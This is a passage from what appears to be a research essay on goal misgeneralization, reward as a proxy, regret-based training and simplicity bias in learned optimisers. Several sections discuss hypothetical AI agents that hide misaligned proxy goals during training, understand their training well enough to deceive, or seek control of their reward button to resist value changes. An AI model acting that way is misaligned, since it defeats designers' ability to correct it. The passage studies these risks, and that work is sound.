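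The agent needs a goal that extends beyond the next update, some understanding of what training selects for, and an expectation that the threat of modification will end. A weak agent probably lacks that understanding. Ruthenis argues that this leaves only a limited window for correction, when the agent is capable enough for its proxies to fail visibly but not yet capable enough to hide them. He expects training to pass through this window fairly quickly. Hubinger and colleagues were more cautious, writing in 2019 that existing systems did not produce dangerous learned optimisers and that nobody knew whether future systems would.

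### Choosing which proxies form

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, agrees that a trained agent won't simply adopt its reward as a goal, but sees this as an opportunity. His argument concerns policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly. In a simple version, each update changes the network's parameters in proportion to

G ∇ log π(a | s)

Here π(a | s) is the probability of taking action a in state s, and ∇ log π(a | s) is the direction in which to change the parameters to make that action more likely. G is the return that followed. The reward affects the size of the update and whether the action becomes more or less likely. The network need not receive the reward as an input or have any concept of it.

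Turner compares reward to a chisel that carves patterns of thought into the agent. Suppose a person presses a reward button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. While the robot works, its network is processing information about rubbish and bins, so the updates strengthen computations for recognising rubbish and putting it away. The robot may later learn that the button causes these updates, but this gives it no particular reason to press the button, because its decisions are about rubbish. It may even have a reason not to, since doing so would train it to press buttons and neglect the rubbish.

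One objection is that training still selects for agents that earn high reward. Turner answers that it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies the reward, such as reaching the goal or putting rubbish away. Evolution selected for genetic fitness without producing people who mainly try to maximise it, so we can't conclude from selection alone that trained agents will seek reward.

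This reasoning led to shard theory, which Turner developed with Quintin Pope. It describes an agent's values as a collection of "shards", drives that past reinforcement has formed and that particular situations activate. Someone might have one drive that responds to friends and another that responds to food, with no single objective behind both. On this view, an agent's values normally consist of proxies, and designers should try to develop good ones.

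Turner therefore advises designers to stop looking for a reward that would be safe to maximise and instead use reward to reinforce the right computations. For example, they should keep the button away from the robot until it can understand what pressing the button would do. In the corridor, they might give the agent keys only when there are locked doors, in the hope that its drive to collect keys stays tied to doors. The essay offers no tested method for producing chosen drives, and whether designers can control drives this closely is an empirical question.

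Turner has narrowed some of his claims. He withdrew an early statement that reward reinforces whatever computations came before it, because this isn't true of policy-gradient methods in general. In the revised essay, he says that reward makes certain actions more likely in certain situations. The essay also applies only to agents that learn without planning from a model. It doesn't cover Sorg and colleagues' bird, which plans with its reward function and does aim at the reward it is given.

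In 2022 Turner expected agents to learn about reward too late for it to become their main goal. He has since conceded that language models already know about reward from their training text, so reinforcement learning could strengthen reward-seeking thoughts from the start. He still predicts that it won't turn them into reward seekers by itself.

### Can designers control the proxies?

The main difficulty for Turner's proposal is that designers can't easily tell which drives they have produced. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent rewarded for light and a button that always turns on a lamp ten seconds later. An agent that values pressing the button behaves the same as one that values light. The delay shows that the reward comes from the lamp, but training that selects only on behaviour can't use this to favour either agent. To tell the agents apart, designers would have to inspect the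 network or find a situation where the two goals lead to different actions. In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues considered sufficiently detailed inspection out of reach.

On Ruthenis's account, even if designers produced the right drives early on, a later and more powerful search might develop them into goals that nobody chose. For example, it is easy to predict what a robot with a drive to put rubbish away will do if it only recognises litter, but harder if it can reconsider what counts as rubbish.

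Turner's best reply uses the selection argument against the pessimists. If training for reward doesn't necessarily produce reward seekers, training for good performance doesn't necessarily produce deceivers either. A robot with an ordinary drive to collect rubbish also performs well, without needing to understand its own training. Anyone who expects a deceiver therefore has to explain why training would produce one before a robot like this. Hubinger and colleagues' scenario requires a goal that extends across updates, and they admit that it is unclear when training would encourage one. Ruthenis proposes a mechanism, but most of its steps are untested.

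Both sides expect a capable agent to protect the values it already has. Turner relies on this to keep the rubbish robot from pressing its reward button. Hubinger and colleagues fear it because a robot with the wrong values would have the same reason to resist correction. In a comment included in Turner's essay, Pope says an AI would probably want control of the button to prevent changes it didn't endorse. Turner's approach therefore requires designers to get the drives right before the agent can defend them, and nobody knows how much time that leaves.

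## Does a correct reward produce the correct goal?

Hubinger and colleagues argued in 2019 that an agent with the right reward might still learn the wrong goal, contrary to what designers assume when they concentrate on fixing the reward. They had only thought experiments as evidence. Since then, researchers have trained small agents on correct rewards in games and mazes, and many of these agents pursued something else as soon as the levels changed. A few extra training levels of the right kind were often enough to prevent this, but finding those levels is difficult.

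### Goals that training can't tell apart

In the earlier case of the lamp and its button, training could not select for an agent that valued light rather than one that valued pressing the button. The goal is unidentifiable in the statistical sense, meaning that no amount of the same kind of data could determine it.

In 2016 Amin and Singh studied a related problem, in which a program watches an agent and tries to infer its reward. They separated two reasons the program may fail. First, doubling every reward doesn't change how an agent should behave in any situation, so no observation can detect the doubling, but it also does no harm. Second, a reward for light and a reward for button presses require different behaviour only after somebody unplugs the lamp, so a program that never sees the lamp unplugged will not learn which reward the agent has.

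Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) point out in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that an agent learning from a reward can face the same ambiguity as the observer. They name two necessary conditions for goal misgeneralization. First, training must be varied enough for the agent to learn skills that work in new levels, since otherwise it memorises sequences of actions and simply fails. Second, there must be a proxy that correlates with the true objective in training and diverges from it later. Neither condition is unusual, but together they don't guarantee that the agent will learn the proxy.

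### The coin at the end of the level

Their paper contains the first experiments designed to produce this failure. Most of them use Procgen, a set of arcade-style games that generate new levels automatically. In one game, CoinRun, the agent starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward of 10 only for reaching a coin. In training, the experimenters put the coin at the right-hand end of every level, next to a wall. They trained the agent for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels, then moved the coin to random places that the agent could reach. The agent still dodged the obstacles, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

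The reward was correct throughout, and 100,000 different layouts had not helped, because the coin was in the same place in all of them. The experimenters then trained further agents with the coin placed at random in a small share of the levels. A share of 2 per cent greatly reduced the failures, and larger shares reduced them further. (One early reader of the results estimated that the 2 per cent had cut the failures by about two-thirds.)

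Even the agents that had never seen a misplaced coin did not ignore it completely. An agent running to the right will hit some coins by accident, so the experimenters worked out how often it would miss a coin it couldn't see. Their agents missed the coin somewhat less often. "Move right" is therefore a good but imperfect description of what the agents learned.

A maze experiment gave a similar result. The agent, a mouse, learned to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner, and it kept going there after the cheese had moved. The experimenters then varied the cheese's position during training within a region around the corner. Larger regions helped, but the agent kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large, even though going to the corner no longer reliably led to the cheese by then.

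### Yellow lines and red lines

In a second maze, the agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89 per cent of the 102 trials where the red line didn't block the way. It's hard to call this a mistake, since nothing in training had indicated whether colour or shape mattered.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) examined this preference more closely in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*. They trained over 1,000 agents in a simplified version of the maze and tested them on more than 10 million episodes. They concluded that the agents had learned to detect the goal through one particular colour channel (the red, green or blue signal in an image). The choice of channel was arbitrary. Repeating the training with a different random seed, which changes only the chance events in training,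 could change the preference, and a few seeds produced agents that behaved quite unlike the rest.

Langosco and colleagues found that their agents behaved consistently across several seeds. Several now seem too few, at least for the choice between colour and shape.

### Keys that open nothing

The experiment closest to a hand-supplied shortcut uses an environment that Matthew Barnett proposed in 2019. The agent moves through a maze of keys and chests and picks up any key it touches. If it reaches a chest while carrying a key, the chest opens and the key disappears. Only opening a chest earns a reward. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key could open a chest and the agent could concentrate on finding keys.

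When Langosco and colleagues reversed the ratio of keys to chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them would never open anything. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys in its inventory, displayed in the top right corner of the screen.

The agent received no reward for collecting keys, yet it behaved much as if it had received a step bonus for them. This is good evidence that removing a shortcut doesn't remove the proxy. The experimenters suggest that the agent learned to collect keys partly because this goal gives more frequent feedback than opening chests. An ordinary detour did little damage, since spending 100 extra steps on keys before the last chest lowers the value of that chest by only about 10 per cent at their discount factor of 0.999. But when the agent went after the keys in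 its own inventory, it lost the chest's reward altogether.

### The actor and the critic

All these agents learned by an actor-critic method, in which one part of the network, the actor, chooses actions and another, the critic, estimates the value of each state. Training uses the critic's estimates to determine which of the actor's choices to reinforce, so one might expect the two to learn the same goal.

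In CoinRun, the actor and the critic learned different goals. Langosco and colleagues compared the critic's value estimates for 950 images from different stages of a level, some with a visible coin and some without. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level, and the coin made no discernible difference. They then let the agent pass through the end wall. The critic gave its highest estimate just before the wall, where the coin had been in training. The actor reached the wall 114 times and each time kept moving right, through the wall.

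The critic had apparently learned to value reaching the wall, and the actor had learned to move right. The actor's goal was a proxy for the critic's, which was itself a proxy for the coin. An agent could therefore pursue the wrong goal even if its critic had learned the true value of every state. This means that designers may not be able to correct an agent's goal by improving its value estimates, for example by supplying a very good potential.

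### Rare levels and regret

If 2 per cent of levels can make such a difference, designers could include levels that separate the proxy from the true goal. But they often don't know what the proxy is, and such levels may be rare. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) studies how training could find them automatically.

A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is best for the proxy is also best for the true goal. It is distinguishing if some policy that is best for the proxy does worse on the true goal than the best possible policy by more than a fixed amount C. A share α of the training levels are distinguishing, and a larger share β of the levels the agent meets after training are distinguishing. The dangerous case is when α is near zero and β is near one.

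Suppose the cheese is in the corner in 99 per cent of training mazes. In the other 1 per cent, the best policy earns 0.8 on average and an agent that heads for the corner earns nothing. Averaged over all the training mazes, the corner-seeking agent earns 0.008 less than the best policy. Real training never reaches the exact optimum, and a run that stops within 0.01 of it may produce the corner-seeking agent. That agent earns 0.72 less than the best policy on average if the cheese is elsewhere in 90 per cent of the mazes it meets later.

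Their first theorem generalises this example. Let returns lie between 0 and 1, and let training accept any policy whose average return is within ε of the best. If α is no larger than ε, training can accept a policy that is optimal for the proxy after deployment and falls more than βC short on the true goal. This is because a proxy-seeker loses nothing in non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 in the others, so its average loss can't exceed α. Whether training ends with such a policy depends on the training method's inductive bias.

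The alternative is to train on regret, which is how far the agent falls short of the best policy for the level it is in:

G(π; θ) = max V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ)

V(π; θ) is the expected return of policy π in level θ, and the maximum is over all policies π′. An adversary chooses the levels where the current agent's regret is highest, and the agent trains to reduce it. Even a single rare level can determine the maximum regret, though it would have little effect on the average. The adversary would therefore give the corner-seeker only mazes with the cheese outside the corner, where its regret is 0.8 instead of 0.008.

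The second theorem concerns an agent whose worst-case regret is within ε of the lowest possible. Because a policy can depend on the level it is in, some policy is optimal in every level, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero. The agent's regret is then at most ε in each level, and therefore in any mixture of levels it meets later.

An adversary that looked only for low rewards would do worse, because it could fill training with mazes in which walls cut off the cheese. Every policy earns zero in those mazes, so the agent has nothing to learn from them. Regret is also zero there, so a regret-seeking adversary leaves them out. The regret-seeking adversary acts somewhat like an opponent in self-play, which corrected AlphaGo Zero's early tendency to favor capturing stones, but it works in single-player tasks.

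The guarantee requires that the adversary can generate the kinds of level the agent will meet and that the reward is correct in them. Alice's reward in the lava example fails the second requirement. A regret-seeking adversary could find maps with lava, but the robot would then learn from her reward to drive through it.

### Testing the adversaries

Abdel Sadek and colleagues built three grid-world tasks and varied the share of distinguishing levels from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10. The table shows roughly what share the agent needed to learn the right goal under ordinary training on a fixed mixture of levels.

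| Task | Proxy goal | Distinguishing levels | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Reach the top left corner | Cheese away from the corner | 10 per cent |
| Cheese on a dish | Reach the dish | Cheese and dish in different places | 1 per cent |
| Keys and chests | Collect keys | 10 keys and 3 chests, instead of 3 and 10 | 10 per cent |

The 2 per cent that worked so well in CoinRun would thus have been too little in two of these three tasks.

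The experimenters tested two kinds of adversary. The simpler one stored high-regret levels and replayed them. The more flexible one also randomly edited them, although in the main experiments an edit could never turn a non-distinguishing level into a distinguishing one. An adversary also needs a figure for the best possible return in each level, and in practice it has to use the highest return the agent has achieved there. For comparison, the experimenters gave some adversaries the exact figure, which they could compute for these small mazes.

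When the cheese was in the corner in 99 per cent of levels, every regret-based method produced the right goal, while ordinary training did not. The flexible adversary with exact figures performed well in all three tasks, even when only 1 level in 100,000 distinguished the right goal from the proxy. When no levels did, the adversaries had none to find, and the method worked only if the experimenters allowed edits that could create them.

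In keys and chests, the flexible adversary did worse than ordinary training when it estimated regret from the agent's own best result. High returns are hard to reach by chance in a level with only three chests, so the agent's best result there stayed low and the adversary underestimated the regret. The estimate is therefore least reliable on tasks where the agent has never done well. People supply shortcuts for those same tasks, so regret-based training is unlikely to replace shortcuts on very hard tasks until somebody finds a better way to estimate the achievable return.

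### Goals left over from earlier training

Designers often use a shortcut early and then withdraw it, which divides training into stages with different rewards. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) studied what agents retain from an earlier stage. Their agents moved through small mazes to reach an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. Some agents had one goal throughout, while others trained for 3 million steps on one goal and then 3 million on a second. The experimenters then put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which it reached first, running 100 episodes for each of 276 pairs of objects.

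The agents' choices were fairly consistent. Brown and Young gave each object an Elo score for each agent, based on three-quarters of the pairs. In 89.7 per cent of the remaining pairs, excluding near ties, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often. Shape generally mattered more than colour, the reverse of what Langosco and colleagues had seen with the yellow gem.

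Goals from the first stage persisted. An agent that learned to reach a blue diamond and then a red cross still strongly favoured blue things and diamonds. Earlier goals could also weaken the learning of later ones. When the first goal was a red diamond and the second a red cross, the agent's preference for red grew stronger, but its preference for crosses was much weaker than that of an agent trained only on the red cross.

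Psychologists know a similar effect in animals as blocking. An animal that already expects food after a tone learns little about a light that later accompanies the tone. The Rescorla–Wagner model of 1972 explains this by making learning depend on the difference between what the animal expects and what it receives. Brown and Young built a model of their agents on similar lines. Each feature has a value, and the value v of an object is the sum over its features. When the only alternative is to reach nothing, the agent reaches the object with probability

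1 / (1 + e⁻ᵛ)

Training on an object raises the values of its features until v reaches a target, and the next stage starts from the values at the end of the previous one. A simplified version, in which all features start at zero and are equally easy to learn, shows how blocking arises. The target in this version is 1.4, at which the agent reaches the object about 80 per cent of the time.

| Feature | Red cross only | Red diamond, then red cross | Red cross, then red diamond |
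|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.70 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| Cross | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.70 |
| Diamond | 0 | 0.70 | 0.35 |

After training on the red diamond, the agent already values a red cross at 0.7 because it is red. Red and cross split the remaining 0.7, so cross gets half of what it would have got in a new agent. In the middle column, the agent still values a red diamond at 1.75, more than the red cross it has just learned to reach. If the two goals share no feature, the model predicts no blocking and no effect of training order. The real agents also showed strong order effects only when the goals shared a feature.

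The full model lets some features gain value faster than others (crosses about twice as fast as red) and lets training on one feature affect another. It uses 57 fitted numbers for all 298 agents, each a network with 4.8 million parameters. It correctly predicted the agent's preferred object in 87.7 per cent of cases, again excluding near ties. A version that considered only the last stage was right in 77.3 per cent, and one that used both goals but ignored their order was right in 87.1 per cent. So an agent's history was very informative, but the order of events added little on average.

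Brown and Young used one type of network and one kind of task, and trained each agent with a single seed. Given the results on colour and shape, the use of a single seed is a reason to be cautious about any individual agent, but less so about averages over many agents.

### Withdrawing a shortcut

These results suggest that an agent may keep a goal after the bonus that produced it ends. If a designer rewards an agent for picking up keys and later rewards it only for leaving the building, the drive to collect keys may persist as long as keys remain on the way out, because nothing in the later training penalizes it. The early bonus could also slow the agent's learning of the intended goal if the agent already reaches the exit reliably by following the keys.

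Experience can overwrite an initial guess only where the guess leads to a worse result. This limits one possible defense of potential-based shaping, that its bonuses are only initial guesses. In Brown and Young's model, training lowers the value of a decoy's features when the decoy is present in a maze, and lowers it more if the agent often goes to the decoy. A designer who has stopped rewarding key collection might therefore leave some keys where collecting them wastes time. Levels with such keys would be distinguishing levels in Abdel Sadek and colleagues' sense, and a regret-seeking adversary might find them without being given information about keys.

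However, none of these experiments involved withdrawing a step bonus. The first-stage goals were separate objects rather than steps towards the second goal, so applying the results to shortcuts is an inference.

### Are these agents too small to have goals?

A sceptic can object that none of these networks has a goal in any interesting sense. The CoinRun agent has no memory and may just have a habit of pressing "right". Its actor's behaviour doesn't match the values its critic assigns. Ramanauskas and Şimşek's agents responded to a colour channel, and a sum of a few feature values predicts most of what Brown and Young's agents did.

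Langosco and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. Their formal definition counts a failure as goal misgeneralization only if pursuit of some goal explains the agent's path better than a fixed rule for responding to what is directly in front of the agent. In a grid world, the method gave a probability of 0.9999 that a path to the wrong place came from a goal-seeker, and 0.07 for a path that wandered at random until it hit a memorised route. But they had scripted these paths themselves, and they concede that the calculation soon becomes impractical in larger environments. The test shows that the definition makes sense, but not whether the CoinRun network satisfies it.

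The sceptic is right about learned optimisers. Langosco and colleagues say their work doesn't demonstrate them, and goal misgeneralization can occur without them. But for a designer, an agent that skilfully avoids every obstacle on its way to the wrong place is already a problem, even if it does so out of habit. The objection is stronger against predictions about larger agents. A network that can work out what keys are for might not hoard them, just as the simulated bird stopped needing its exploration reward once it could plan eight steps ahead.

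An experiment could settle much of this. Researchers would train agents of increasing size on keys and chests with a correct reward, and some of the agents would be able to plan with a world model. Each size would get many seeds and the same share of levels that distinguish valuing keys from valuing chests. The researchers would then stop all training on reward and let the agents observe that chests now open without keys. An agent that values keys only as a means of opening chests should stop collecting them once its world model reflects the change. Psychologists use a similar test on rats, in which they make a food unappealing and check whether the rat still presses the lever for it.

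An agent that kept collecting keys might have a proxy goal or only a habit. To tell these apart, the researchers could place keys where the agent can reach them only by doing something it never needed to do in training, such as moving a block, which an agent acting from habit should fail to do. If large planning agents moved blocks to get useless keys, it would be hard to argue that only small networks learn proxies. If hoarding instead disappeared as planning improved, the early results would look like a limitation of simple agents. The researchers should also include a group trained without any levels that distinguish the two goals. The reward can't favour either goal in that group, so any preference that held across seeds would have to come from the inductive bias of the training method.

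## Does compression favour the true objective or a proxy?

When no training level separates two goals, the inductive bias of the training method determines which one the agent learns. The bias people discuss most is a preference for short descriptions. It seems to favour an agent that has one goal and works out the rest, since a long list of drives takes longer to describe. But some proxy may have a shorter description than the true objective, and an agent may need a very long time to work out how to act on a goal that is short to describe.

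### Search is short, but so are proxies

In the maze with 10,000 junctions, a program that finds a path is shorter than a list of turns. Hubinger and colleagues expect compression to favour search most strongly where details vary widely but the broad structure stays the same. Go, chess and shogi have far too many positions to list, yet tree search guided by rules of thumb plays all three well. A network classifying random noise would gain nothing from compression, because noise has no structure to exploit.

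A wide variety of tasks has a similar effect. They measure selection in bits, each of which halves the set of policies still under consideration, and ask whether training should spend its bits on ready-made behaviour or on an ability to search. Suppose training supplies 10,000 bits, and every bit of search the agent can do for itself costs 100 of them. With 10 kinds of task, ready-made behaviour gets 1,000 bits per task, while search provides only 100. With 1,000 kinds of task, ready-made behaviour gets 10 bits per task and search still provides 100, because the agent can direct all of it at whichever task it faces. (The figures are invented. The paper calls its own formula a toy model, and it assumes that every kind of task needs a completely different policy.)

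None of this determines what the agent searches for. Hubinger and colleagues argue that some proxy will usually have a shorter description than the true objective, because many goals match the objective in training and several of them are likely to be short. For example, suppose the true objective takes 20 bits to describe. There are about a million shorter binary descriptions, and if one in 10,000 of them specifies a goal that fits the training levels equally well, about 105 proxies are shorter than the objective.

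They add that ruling out every shorter rival gets exponentially harder as the objective gets longer. The number of rivals does grow exponentially, but the number of extra training levels needed to eliminate them need not. If each new level eliminated half of the remaining rivals, seven levels would eliminate all 105, and fewer than 400 would be enough for a 400-bit objective. As before, the difficulty is finding such levels.

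Proxies have a particular advantage when the agent's observations contain little about the objective. To care directly about spreading their genes, early humans would have needed an inborn model of DNA and of everything that affects reproduction. The human genome had little room for this model because it holds roughly 750 megabytes, far too little to specify each connection in the brain. Pain and sweetness come through the senses, so goals about them can take little information to specify. Neural networks don't have this bottleneck because training sets their parameters directly.

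A network may also be able to use a shorter description of the true objective. If the agent's world model already includes a concept of what its designers want, its goal can point to that concept instead of restating it. Hubinger and colleagues note that a deceptive agent can refer to the true objective in the same way, and its own goal can be as short as any proxy.

### A count with invented numbers

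Suppose an agent consists of a world model, a 1,000-bit planner and a goal. Every version of the agent has the same world model, so its length doesn't affect the comparison. The true objective takes 400 bits to write out in full, or 20 bits as a pointer to a concept in the world model. Three proxies take 15 bits each, plus 20 bits for their relative weights. A single proxy that matched the objective perfectly in training, as redness matched doors, takes 15 bits.

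| Goal | Bits for the goal | Total length | Steps to find the means | Length plus log₂ of steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One perfectly correlated proxy | 15 | 1,015 | 2¹⁰ | 1,025 |
| Pointer to the objective | 20 | 1,020 | 2⁶⁰ | 1,080 |
| Three weighted proxies | 65 | 1,065 | 2¹⁰ | 1,075 |
| Objective written out | 400 | 1,400 | 2⁶⁰ | 1,460 |

The pointer is 45 bits shorter than the three proxies combined but 5 bits longer than the single proxy. A preference for short descriptions therefore favours the true objective over a set of proxies if the agent already has the right concept, but not over a simple proxy that training never contradicts.

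The last column uses a measure proposed by Leonid Levin, which adds the base-2 logarithm of a program's running time to its length, so doubling the running time adds one bit. An agent given only its final goal has to work out which keys, doors and tools will help, which takes 2⁶⁰ steps in this example. With the three proxies, much of that work is already done, so 2¹⁰ steps are enough. The pointer now totals 1,080 and the three proxies 1,075, which reverses their order.

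Levin's measure penalises running time very lightly. At a billion steps per second, 2⁶⁰ steps take about 36 years and 2¹⁰ take about a microsecond, yet the penalties differ by only 50 bits. The pointer would still rank ahead of the three proxies if finding the means took just under 2⁵⁵ steps, or a little over a year. An agent that has to act within a second can take only about 2³⁰ steps, so a fixed time limit can exclude a short program that Levin's measure would rank first.

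The count also assumes the agent starts from scratch each time. If it can keep notes, it can work out once that locked doors need keys and then reuse the conclusion. Hubinger and colleagues expect such memory to favour learned optimisers, because it reduces the time per decision. The agent's initial description stays 1,020 bits long even as its memory fills with subgoals.

The planner may also add less complexity than it seems to. A network that predicts people well probably has to represent planning, because people plan, and Hubinger and colleagues suggest that it could reuse that machinery for its own decisions. This would make a learned optimiser more likely, whether its goal was the true objective or a proxy.

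### Does training look for short programs?

In 2022 the alignment researcher John Wentworth argued that training favours solutions with shorter descriptions. A solution that fixes fewer of a network's parameters leaves more of them free to vary, so it occupies a larger share of all possible parameter settings and training is more likely to find it. If each extra bit of description halves that share, the single proxy in the table is 32 times as likely as the pointer, and the pointer is about 35 trillion times as likely as the three proxies.

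On this view, training is unlikely to produce a large collection of drives, each tied to its own situation, because that would take too many bits. Wentworth expected a general problem-solving ability combined with a few simple goals. He didn't assume that these goals would match the true objective, and guessed that human values come from tens of simple proxies.

Ivan Vendrov at first agreed, provided that training covered a huge number of tasks, but then argued that gradient descent doesn't select for short programs. Human programmers do, because short programs are easier to write and analyse, and a programmer's time usually costs more than a computer's. But the shortest program may be extremely slow. One very short way to sort 20 cards is to shuffle them until they happen to be in order, which takes about 2⁶¹ shuffles on average.

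A network has a fixed computation budget, perhaps 50 sequential steps with a hundred million multiplications in each. Search uses computation that could have gone into better learned responses. Vendrov also thought that people had misread the evidence for a simplicity bias. A common training technique penalises large parameters, but a network with small parameters isn't necessarily a short program.

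Wentworth replied that efficient search rarely means trying every option. A planner can drop a constraint from a problem and use the easier version as a guide. In a maze, for example, it can ignore the walls and use the straight-line distance to the exit. This method works on many kinds of problem, and it is repeatedly useful because solving one problem usually involves solving smaller ones of other kinds. An agent that had learned it could produce its own rough potentials, like those Ng and colleagues built by hand, without storing a list of subgoals.

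This reply made Vendrov think learned search was substantially more likely, although he still rejected the argument from compactness. He thought the point about smaller problems applied only to recurrent networks, which feed their results back into themselves, and not to the transformers used for language models. But a transformer that writes out its reasoning also reads its own output, and can spend thousands of passes on one problem. The fixed limit on computation in a single pass is therefore a weaker objection to search by such a model, though every pass still takes computation.

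### One fixed goal, or a rule for producing goals

Turner doubted that it would be practical for an agent to run a search with a fixed objective in every situation, except in tiny mazes. He expected a network to store the results of useful computations and apply them where they fit. He pointed out that people, the only general intelligences available for comparison, work this way. Wentworth regarded stored results and rules of thumb as part of any good search, so the two disagreed less than it first appeared. The remaining dispute is whether the agent also has a goal that it uses to revise those stored results when they stop being useful.

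Pope accepted that compression favours search, but applied the same reasoning to goals. Suppose an agent needs a different 15-bit goal in each of 100 situations. Listing these goals takes at least 1,500 bits, but a rule that derives each goal from the situation might take only 60. With the planner, the total is 1,060 bits, only 40 more than with the pointer. So an agent with a short description can still have goals that change with context.

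Ruthenis thought this was mostly a difference in wording, since a person who wants to win will aim for checkmate in chess and for goals in football. Pope answered that a rule for producing goals isn't itself a goal, just as a search procedure isn't a plan. The distinction matters in unfamiliar situations. An agent that wants to win will try to find out what counts as winning, whereas Pope's agent will probably aim for something that resembles what earned reward in similar situations.

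Ruthenis's *In Defense of Wrapper-Minds* gives a different argument for why training would produce a single goal. A wrapper-mind is an agent whose abilities all serve one fixed goal. Ruthenis argues that varied training removes competing goals as well as making fixed heuristics fail, because some episodes leave the agent so short of resources that using any of them for another goal lowers its reward.

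In the discussion that followed, he restated the argument in terms of memory. If an environment is too varied for the agent to store every heuristic it needs, the agent must be able to generate new ones. Training will then adjust the generator to produce heuristics that serve the reward.

One commenter objected that an agent with a different goal could earn just as much reward if it understood its training, and would therefore survive selection. Defining "varied enough" to exclude such agents would make the conclusion true by definition. The generator could also serve the agent's existing drives, much as people plan to get whatever they want. Ruthenis conceded that real training would probably produce a generator aimed at a proxy.

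The memory argument seems right that, with enough variety, an agent can't store a complete list of subgoals and has to work some of them out. But an agent that worked out the means to a proxy could meet this need equally well.

### Evidence of a simplicity bias

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024) measured language models' bias towards simplicity in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, using number sequences generated from short formulas. For example, (2 + i) × i gives 0, 3, 8, 15 and so on. They defined a sequence's complexity as the length of the shortest formula that produces it. The probability that GPT-3 assigned to a sequence fell exponentially as the sequence's complexity rose, and the largest version of the model favoured simple sequences more strongly than much smaller versions did.

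GPT-2 networks with random parameters were exponentially more likely to generate simple sequences, such as one symbol repeated ten times, than complex ones, so training wasn't the only cause of the bias towards simplicity. Networks trained on text had a stronger bias.

The bias isn't universal, however. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2024) gave random parameters to networks of many designs and measured the complexity of the functions that the networks computed. Their measures included how rapidly the output changes as the input varies and how far a standard compression method could shrink the outputs. Networks made of ReLUs, units that pass on positive signals and block negative ones, almost always computed simple functions. Networks made of some other units, such as sine functions, computed much more complex ones when they were deep or had large parameters.

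They also built a network with no preference for low frequencies. Before training, its functions looked like white noise, and it was useless in practice. They suggest that designers have settled on components such as ReLUs because these favour simple functions, which suit most real data.

In another of their experiments, a network had to estimate a number from an image of a handwritten digit beside a coloured band. Both the digit and the colour predicted the answer in training, and the experimenters later tested each separately. Networks with a strong bias towards simplicity relied on the colour. When the experimenters scaled up the signals inside the networks, which shifted the bias towards complexity, accuracy on the digit rose and then fell. A preference for simplicity can therefore cause a network to learn a shortcut. Designers can weaken the preference, but how far they should weaken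 it depends on how complex the intended feature is.

The amount of data matters as well. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat a learner as a compressor that minimises

L(p) + N × D(p)

Here L(p) is the length of a model p in bits, N is the number of training examples, and D(p) is the average number of extra bits needed per example because p predicts imperfectly. A simple shortcut has a small L(p), so it gives the smallest total when data are scarce. As N grows, the shortcut's errors add up, until a longer and more accurate model needs fewer bits in total.

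The formula covers classifiers, but it can also be applied to the four goals counted earlier. Suppose the single proxy fails in a few training levels, with an average loss of 0.01 bits per episode. The pointer is 5 bits longer than the proxy, so compression favours the pointer after 500 episodes. The written-out objective is 385 bits longer than the proxy, so compression favours it over the proxy only after 38,500 episodes. If the proxy never fails in training, D is zero and no amount of the same training will favour the true objective. This was true of the first CoinRun agents, because the coin never moved during their training.

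More data can also do harm. In Marty and colleagues' test, a network had to judge whether a handwritten digit was smaller or greater than 5. Each image also had a colour and a small watermark that depended on the source of the data. Memorising the watermarks takes many bits but improves predictions on the training sources, so the theory predicts that a network will learn them only when it has enough data. The trained networks did move from one kind of feature to another in the predicted order. By the same reasoning, if a training reward contains systematic mistakes, a longer goal that includes them could eventually displace a shorter one that matches what the designers want.

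### Simple functions and simple goals

These experiments measured the simplicity of outputs and functions, but the dispute is about the simplicity of goals. An agent's policy is a function, and its goal is only one part of a program that might compute that function. "Checkmate the opponent" is a short goal, but the chess policy needed to pursue it is very complicated. A robot that always moves right has a very simple policy and may have no goal.

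A bias towards simple functions can even make a network less likely to learn search. In a maze, moving a single wall can change the best first step, so a good planner's actions can change abruptly when its input changes slightly. Such a policy is complex by Teney and colleagues' frequency measure, however short the planner's program is. The same is true of the parity function, which checks whether a list of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones. It takes one line of code, but changing any single entry reverses the answer, and it is hard for standard networks to learn.

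A goal's length also depends on the language used to describe it. Marty and colleagues note that a learning algorithm may have prior knowledge built into its basic operations, which makes some models shorter for that algorithm than for other learners. A 5-bit difference between two goals could easily reverse in another network. In Brown and Young's mazes, for instance, the X shape was the most salient feature and black the least, although a person can name either with one word.

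So Goldblum and colleagues' results give some support to Wentworth's premise that networks favour simplicity. They don't show that networks favour agents with few goals, and a language model's tendency to repeat itself isn't evidence about whether an agent would adopt the true objective or a proxy.

### A network that learned to plan

Direct evidence of learned search comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) examined an agent that had no built-in planning procedure. The researchers trained simple classifiers, called probes, on the agent's internal state and could recover, for each square of the board, representations of where the agent and the boxes would move later. The agent also seemed to consider variations on its plan, which the researchers regard as suggestive of search. Its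 plans contained mistakes, mostly about how it could move when it wasn't pushing a box.

This result counts against a blanket claim that gradient descent never produces search. But Vendrov had already made an exception for puzzles with few regularities to exploit, and the Sokoban network was recurrent, the type he thought most likely to learn search. We also can't tell from the result whether compression was responsible. An agent might learn to plan because planning solves more puzzles, even if its training method has no preference for short programs.

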